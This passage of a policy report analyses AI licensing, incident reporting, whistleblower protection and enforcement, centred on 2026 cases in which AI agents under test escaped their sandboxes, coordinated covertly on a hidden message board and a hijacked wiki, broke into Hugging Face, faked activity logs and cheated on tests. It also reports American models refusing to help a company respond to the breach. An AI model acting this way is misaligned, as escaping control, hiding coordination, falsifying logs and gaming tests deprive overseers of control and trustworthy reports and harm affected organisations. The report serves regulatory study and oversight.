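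A law can set a number for some of these decisions, as the example does with 5% for extra training, but the number would be chosen for convenience. Officials can make the others, as long as they give reasons that a developer can dispute and a court can review.

### Lessons from drugs, reactors and aircraft

Drug regulation shows the risk of treating a regulator's silence as approval. Under the US law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. When an application for thalidomide arrived in 1960, the reviewer Frances Kelsey doubted the safety evidence but could not prove that the drug was harmful. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress made companies wait for explicit approval. An AI law that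 allowed automatic release after 90 days would also depend on a reviewer persistent enough to keep restarting the review period.

The lesson from nuclear power is to agree on the final tests before a company spends most of the money. US regulators used to approve a reactor's construction first and decide whether it could operate only after it was built. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost billions of dollars but never ran commercially, after local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a combined licence, which lists the inspections, tests and acceptance criteria before construction begins. Before a developer starts training a model, an AI authority could likewise publish the test results that would lead it to refuse a release. Its list would be less complete, because a model's abilities emerge in training instead of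 being designed in advance like a reactor's behaviour.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows why a safety assessment must be reopened after a major change. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing first assessed an automatic flight-control system that could move the horizontal tail 0.6 degrees at a time, and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Key officials did not learn of the change. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings activated the system on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. An AI developer that tests its own model on a regulator's behalf could likewise submit its results and then give the model more tools or more time to work on a task, so someone outside the company has to check for such changes.

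### Objections to licensing

Licensing could protect the companies that already lead the market, because they can pay for lawyers and wait months for a decision. King & Spalding report that leading AI companies proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which supervises US stockbrokers. A high compute threshold would exempt most start-ups, since any company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can also afford an application. Officials could still grow close to the companies they regulate, because an authority with five or six applicants would depend on them for information and its staff may hope to work for them later. Publishing the reasons for decisions and making officials wait before joining a licence holder would reduce that problem but not remove it.

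Delay is a more serious drawback than some supporters of prior review admit. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* promised a great deal of security with little or no harm to innovation. But if a developer released four major models a year and each review took the full 90 days, it would have a model under review for up to 360 days a year. Delay also harms people who would use a new model defensively, for example to find flaws in their own software. The authority could reserve full reviews for large increases in ability and require only notice for security fixes.

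Opponents also warn that delays will help Chinese developers. The five senators feared that customers would turn to Chinese models if access to American ones became unpredictable. They added that when OpenAI's models broke into a company's systems in July, the company had to use a Chinese model in its response because American models refused to help. This argument is stronger against sudden, unexplained orders than against a fixed review period, which customers and developers can plan around.

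Weak tests would produce many mistaken refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in every 100 models are too dangerous to release, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It would flag four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones. If the authority refused every flagged model, about 70% of its refusals would be wrong, and one dangerous model would still be released. But without licensing, the developer would make the same decision with the same tests, and it has more reason than an authority to release. An authority should not refuse a model on one doubtful score. It can order a second test or limit who may use the model, and refuse outright only when the failure is clearer, such as when a tester steals the weights.

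A government could also misuse the power for political ends, for example by delaying a critic's model or demanding friendlier answers about the president. The senators' letter does not show that the June order had such a motive, but without published standards outsiders could hardly have detected one. In that case officials had this power without a licensing law, which weakens the objection, and a statute could narrow it. Romney's bill limits the grounds for refusal to a closed list of weapons and cyber risks, which would rule out refusing a model for its political opinions. However, appeals under the bill go to the Commerce Secretary, who serves the president. The court review in the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft would protect better against misuse, and it comes closer to the independent judges Cruz asked for.

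Open models are the hardest case because, once a developer has published the weights, the authority can withdraw the licence but cannot recall the copies. Romney's bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both count publishing a model as deployment, so officials could examine it beforehand. They could also demand more evidence than for a model on the developer's servers, such as a year of monitored use. A national authority cannot impose these checks on weights published abroad. The senators describe Chinese models as rapidly closing the gap with American ones. An American licence, like strong security for weights, might therefore achieve only a short delay unless China restricted its own open models too.

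## Incident reports and protection for staff who speak up

A regulator can suspend a model only if it learns that something has gone wrong. The developer usually knows first and may prefer to keep quiet. Lawmakers have therefore required developers to report serious incidents and protected employees who disclose problems their employer has not reported.

An incident report starts when staff notice an event and decide whether it meets a legal definition. If it does, the company has a limited time to send certain facts to an authority. Someone then has to find the cause, and the authority has to share what was learned with people who can prevent a repeat. The first serious test of the new reporting rules came in the summer of 2026, when AI models broke into other organisations' systems.

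### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's largest incident began in training runs that spring. According to the company's report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One team noticed both in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and restarted its tests of hacking ability, but the leaders responsible for the repair did not know that the agents had a message board.

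Some OpenAI agents could not solve their test problems and looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 11 July they began running their own commands on its servers, and later obtained some private data. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected its models to the break-in the next day and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

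Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's main models. Both models had weaker safeguards than usual because OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of their abilities.

In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it as a message board. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems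 during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### What developers must report, and how soon

California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
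- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same four, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 does too. The EU's AI Act instead defines a "serious incident" by the harm that results, and the EU Code adds deadlines for each kind of harm.

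| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The four incidents above | The same four | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | A finding that it happened, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Not specified | Awareness that the model was involved |
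| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline | No separate deadline |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same |

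The original New York State Senate text defined incidents more widely, covering events, including a model acting on its own, that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. Governor Hochul wanted California's language instead. Legislators gave up the wider definition but kept the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" trigger. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls keeping these two provisions a significant reversal of Hochul's proposal. Under the narrower definition, the 72-hour deadline will apply to very few events.

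The EU has a second reporting regime that companies can easily confuse with the first. Article 73 of the AI Act sets reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring. Draft guidance by the European Commission (2025) explains these rules and expressly excludes general-purpose models. The Commission published a separate reporting template for those models in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

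### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

Only SB 53's clause on deception could apply, since no published account mentions an injury or close to $1 billion in damage. If the models were above the act's compute threshold, four elements would have to be met for the clause to apply.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which removes much of that doubt.

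The deception qualifies only if it helped the agents get around controls or monitoring. The agents plainly got around the controls that kept them offline, but the faked logs would need to have helped them do that or avoid detection.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test measured hacking, and Arnold and Llerena think it was arguably not designed to elicit this kind of deception. A company could reply that any hacking test invites a model to get around restrictions.

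The hardest element to establish is a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that the damage was limited and that most improvements in a model's abilities make the possible consequences of its actions more serious. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

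Jonathan Snow, of California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the logs 16 days later. Their evidence makes the case for a duty to report stronger than Snow's answer suggests, but a company could still deny the duty in good faith. This is a serious flaw in a reporting rule, because officials often need the report to find out whether a model deceived anyone.

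New York's act was not yet in force. In the EU, the break-in fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which explicitly includes cyberattacks. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code and Meta has not. But the EU's rules cover models that a developer places, or plans to place, on the EU market, and OpenAI had no such plans for the research model that did most of the damage. The Commission has a stronger case for applying the rules to GPT-5.6 Sol, because agents running on it copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset, and the Code counts a version with weaker safeguards as the same model.

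Without the Code, the answer is less certain because the Act's definition doesn't mention cyberattacks, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. The Commission could argue that compromised servers count as serious harm to property, or that taking personal data broke rules that protect a fundamental right.

The deadline OpenAI would have faced depends on whose knowledge starts the reporting period. The table assumes in each case that the event met the definition and, for New York, that the act was in force.

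| Rule | Deadline if the clock started on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection | Deadline if it started by 31 May, after a team saw the message board and internet access |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 23 July | 3 June |
| EU Code (cybersecurity breach) | 25 July | 5 June |
| SB 53 | 4 August | 15 June |

If the deadlines are counted from 20 July, OpenAI told the public before any of them passed, although a blog post does not replace a report to the authorities. The earlier dates all fall more than three weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. If the reporting period starts only when senior managers understand an event, a company gains time by passing warnings up slowly. A rule could prevent this by starting the period when any employee with safety or security duties learns the relevant facts.

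The same definitions apply to the other developers. The deception clause would be hard to apply to Anthropic, which found that its models had concealed nothing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that neither Anthropic's incidents nor Meta's triggered SB 53. The Code's five-day limit would apply to Anthropic and Google for any serious breach involving a model covered by EU law. Meta would only have to meet the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay", and could argue that its incident caused none of the harms the Act lists.

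### The report on the German wiki

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived.

In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) argues that the event was probably below the Act's threshold. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and no published account identifies a breach of fundamental rights. Agents filled a dormant wiki with messages, which is also far from serious harm to property. The event might instead fall under the Code's cybersecurity category, but if anyone could edit the wiki, there may have been no security breach. Euronews (2026) says the Act obliges companies to report "misalignment incidents", but the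 Act's definition requires one of the listed harms.

Hennis has the better reading of the Act. OpenAI may have filed anyway because it had just called for wider disclosure and because, under the Code, a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". If the event counted as serious harm to property, the Code allowed 15 days to report it. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before they spoke publicly, but they could have told the Commission in confidence during that time. Without the filing date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company filed late.

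The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki exposed a gap in the EU's rules too. A model can ignore its developer's limits without breaching anyone's security or doing measurable harm. A developer and its competitors would want to know if the developer's models had begun to coordinate in secret, but neither the Act nor SB 53 clearly requires this to be reported.

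### From the report to the lesson

SB 53's reporting form requires four facts. OpenAI could have submitted something like this: "11 July 2026. A model deceived us to get around our controls. During a test, agents left their environment and entered another company's systems. Internal use: yes." The state would have learned less from that report than from newspaper coverage. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

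The EU Code requires much more. The first report must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final version must analyse the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed.

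According to OpenAI's August account, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Knowing this cause gives other developers a reason to check their tests for impossible tasks and to train models to stop when they encounter one. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The company already monitored many other training runs this way, but not these tests.

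*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators need an agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review a developer's report, but the act does not expressly let it demand any of these. CSET's older *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does for air crashes. The board cannot fine anyone, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

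California exempts incident reports from its public records law, as New York will. The California office may share them with the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. From January 2027 it must also publish a yearly report with anonymised totals, and New York's office must do so from 2028. Anonymity will be difficult with so few developers. If there is only one incident in a year, any description detailed enough to teach the other developers much will identify the company.

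Secrecy also leaves journalists and volunteers to compile the public record. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, contains a summary written by AI. The summary gives a total of more than 15,000 unauthorised edits to the wiki but dates them to spring 2024, two years too early.

Victims may need information sooner than regulators do. The reporting provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code do not require a developer to notify an organisation attacked by its model, although data breach laws may. OpenAI told Hugging Face a day after linking its model to the attack. With a longer delay, Hugging Face could have kept searching for a human attacker.

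### What aviation learned about punishment

A developer that reports an incident invites questions it might have avoided by hiding it. After OpenAI's disclosure, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They had good reason to, but their demand may make other companies less willing to report incidents.

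Fines can outweigh a company's incentive to hide incidents only if they are large or discovery is likely. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. If a company thinks a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out, its expected fine is at most $200,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

American aviation protects people who report safety problems. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

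The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it will generally not fine or suspend a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

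Aviation's system mainly protects individuals who admit their own mistakes. A large AI company has lawyers and can bear a fine, so giving it immunity would be too generous. A better rule would bar officials from using a prompt and honest report as evidence for a fine, but let them punish the underlying breach if they can prove it with other evidence. Penalties for late or false reports would be much higher than under SB 53. The Code's statement that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing is a weaker protection, because it does not limit how the Commission may use the information in the report.

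### The case for reporting near misses

The United crew's escape was a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, counts them as incidents.

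The AI Act does not mention near misses. Under the Code, they can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework, and reports of serious incidents must include any data on near misses that seem connected. But signatories don't have to report near misses separately to the AI Office. If OpenAI had been required to report what its staff saw in late May, regulators could have asked questions weeks before the break-in.

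The main objection is that there would be too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If one test attempt in a thousand involved forbidden probing, a developer that ran a million attempts a month would have a thousand cases to report. Officials would stop reading the reports, and developers might look less carefully to find fewer incidents.

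Sorting near misses by how far they got would reduce this burden. A developer could report within days whenever a model reached a system it had no permission to use, even if it did no damage. The developer could send quarterly totals, with a few examples, for attempts that its safeguards blocked. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports for many events. They want regulators to have the power to change which events must be reported, because a surprising event may become routine within a year.

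Some developers now also want broader rules. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has asked California to strengthen SB 53 and is writing its own disclosure framework. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that the law should cover the next incident no matter which company it comes from.

### Protection for employees

Employees who speak up make it harder for a company to hide problems. SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

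An employee who sues under the act must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The developer then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. When deciding whether to order temporary relief before the case ends, the court must consider whether the retaliation would scare other employees into silence. It can also make the developer pay the employee's legal costs.

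Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers see the reports at least every three months, except those that accuse them personally. Even with an anonymous channel, a manager can probably guess who reported a problem if only five people know about it.

SB 53's definition of "covered employee" includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor would not qualify, and a training engineer who noticed strange messages between agents might not either. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation of law. But if an incident is below the reporting threshold, keeping it secret may not break any law, so SB 53's narrow definition of an incident also weakens protection for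 people who reveal incidents it leaves out.

New York's amended act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code, the chapter's lead drafters urged the AI Office to open its own channel for whistleblowers. The office did so in November 2025, with an online tool that accepts anonymous reports and lets the office's staff ask the sender questions without learning who they are. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

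In the US Senate, the Republican Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company with authority over the problem. A worker fired for such a report could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

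### The October dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

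The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can share more than a confidentiality policy allows while trying to warn someone about a danger, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against its critics. To judge this case, outsiders would need to know what the three shared and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

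The three researchers probably count as covered employees under SB 53 if their work included assessing the risk of critical incidents. But METR, a private organisation, is not among the recipients the act lists, so telling it about a danger would not in itself protect them. The Senate bill has the same gap. If the researchers had also raised a qualifying danger with a manager, and could show that this contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

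European law might protect staff only if it covered their employment, which would depend partly on where they worked. The Code gives them little protection. It mentions non-retaliation against people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the authorities as one example of a healthy risk culture, not as a separate duty.

Legislators could close the gap by adding outside evaluators to the list of protected recipients. A developer could reasonably object that its staff might then pass trade secrets or details of security flaws to any group that called itself an evaluator. To prevent this, the protection could cover only evaluators that the developer has hired or a regulator has approved, and only information relevant to the risk they are assessing. If METR qualified, Korbak's case would depend on what the researchers shared, and OpenAI could not win merely because METR was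 not a protected recipient.

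## Supervisors, penalties and the first enforcement cases

Incident reports and warnings from staff achieve little unless an authority acts on them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and order their models off the market, but it began by asking questions. California has gone further and sued OpenAI under laws much older than the technology.

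### The AI Office's powers, from dialogue to recall

The AI Office's powers over developers, in order of severity, are:

1. Dialogue: Officials discuss with a developer how it assesses and reduces risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these informal talks the "first tool of choice".
2. Information request: Under Article 91 of the AI Act, officials can demand documents such as a model's technical documentation or the developer's risk reports.
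3. Model evaluation: If the documents are not enough, or the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, officials can test the model themselves or appoint outside experts. Article 92 lets them request access to the model, including its source code.
4. Ordered mitigation: Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a particular risk.
5. Fine: Article 101 allows up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.
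6. Restriction or recall: Article 93 also lets the Commission limit a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that a developer may be fined just for refusing a request, answering it inaccurately or denying access to a model.

The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and must first share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

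A developer can also offer commitments to address a systemic risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and close the case early. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this with EU competition law, under which companies often settle without a formal finding that they broke the rules. A settlement can change a developer's behaviour years before a court case would, though it achieves little if the commitments are vague. It also leaves open whether the developer's earlier conduct was legal, so other developers learn less from it.

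### Whether the office has enough staff

A Commission official told Soares that in July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for enforcement, but the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, counted only about 35 people working on enforcement. She wanted them to focus on the few companies that develop the most capable models. Pour Demain, which also favours strong enforcement, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is more than twice the current size of the compliance and safety teams combined.

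The shortage is less severe than it looks because there are few leading developers. If the 72 people in those two teams divided their time equally among twelve developers, each would have the equivalent of six officials watching it. The developers also have to produce most of the evidence, and the office can bring in outside experts for difficult tests.

But verifying evidence takes more work than reading it. In November, Pour Demain and two other groups published an open letter, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, complaining that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. To do that, the office would need its own engineers and computing power, and more lawyers would not help much. Outside experts are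 also scarce, as the shortage of auditors shows.

The office's workload may also grow. In May, Christoph wrote that a package of amendments then under negotiation would make the office the only supervisor of AI products whose maker also built the underlying model. The EU has since adopted the package, and if the final text kept this provision, the office has to supervise many more products as well as the models behind them.

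### The first information requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The new requests showed that the office expected developers to have used the first year to classify their models, prepare their documents and either sign the EU Code or find another way to comply. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

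In May, Christoph had said the office could begin by sending routine requests to every company that had signed the Code, or by waiting for a particular failure. The August requests were closer to the first option, which lets officials find weak practices before they become normal. The requests also give the office a record to compare with a developer's later statements.

The incidents of 2026 then led the Commission to ask more specific questions. Uuk, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, reports that by late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Act's reporting rules had not given officials a complete count.

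The open letter called on the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Less than four months of enforcement is too short to conclude that officials are unwilling to take these steps. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a formal case against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. But Christoph points out that the team enforcing that act was larger and had experience from competition cases.

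### California's case against OpenAI

In September 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta had cleared OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier under a binding agreement. The agreement included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

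At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew were good at hacking and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by presenting its tests as strictly controlled and constantly supervised. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*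 (2026), the complaint also alleges that the company failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had reported that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had gone rogue at companies that kept quiet about it. The investigation produced a partial answer for one company. But the complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control, so the total may combine serious attacks with brief visits to forbidden websites.

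The state accuses OpenAI of withholding the details that would settle this. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If a court agrees, it could order OpenAI to hand over more, but officials may still wait months for records they wanted in September.

The two sides also differ on how OpenAI discovered the break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August report, however, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, two days before the company contacted Hugging Face. The state's case depends heavily on how well OpenAI monitored its tests. None of the state's allegations has gone to trial yet.

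OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company took misalignment seriously and would continue to work with the Attorney General on industry-wide safety standards.

Anthropic, Google and Meta have had similar incidents, so it is fair to ask whether Bonta will investigate them too. Those incidents are a weaker defence against the claims themselves, because if every lab knew about the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The comparison would help OpenAI more if it could show that its safeguards were as good as those of other careful developers.

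### Why SB 53 is missing from the title page

The complaint's title page cites two statutes but not SB 53. Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, an activity that interferes with the rights or safety of a whole community.

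This leaves open whether OpenAI complied with SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 to show that a practice was unlawful, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute. But suing under the older laws has several advantages.

The state does not have to prove that the break-in met SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident, because the older laws have no such threshold. A state official had already said that the break-in fell short of SB 53's threshold.

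Bonta also avoids the argument over which of OpenAI's documents is its legal framework, because under the Unfair Competition Law a misleading statement can count wherever the company published it. The Preparedness Framework can therefore be evidence against OpenAI even if it is voluntary. The argument over documents had already complicated the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune wrote in February might become the first test of SB 53.

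SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines, whereas the older laws let a judge order the company to change how it works. The state is seeking such an order, measures to end the alleged nuisance, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation.

SB 53's maximum of $1 million is 400 times that $2,500 fine, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If the court counted misleading statements by the number of people they reached, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in fines against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one, counting individual misleading communications about its pelvic implants as separate violations.

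The state still has to persuade a judge that a company's internal tests can be a public nuisance. It argues that the danger continues because similar attacks followed and any computer connected to the internet could be a target. OpenAI could respond that it has since improved its safeguards. Each incident the state can prove, especially a recent one, would weaken that response.

General laws are useful when a specialised law has gaps, but they give developers less notice of what they have to do. SB 53 at least requires a company to publish a framework and follow it. A company cannot learn from the Unfair Competition Law how to isolate a test environment. If California wins, the judge's order may supply some of the detail that the legislature left out, but it would bind only OpenAI.

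### Other investigations and lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June over harm to ChatGPT users. The state alleges negligence and public nuisance, among other claims, and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation of its deceptive practices law, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

In August, after several states wrote a joint letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena of its own about the break-in. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight", although the investigation had just begun.

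Four non-profit organisations have sued a wider group of developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same California statute as Bonta but seeks only a court order. This lawsuit addresses OpenAI's objection to being singled out, but private organisations, unlike the Attorney General, must show that the practice they are challenging cost them money or property. A court could therefore dismiss the case without considering whether the developers are dangerous.

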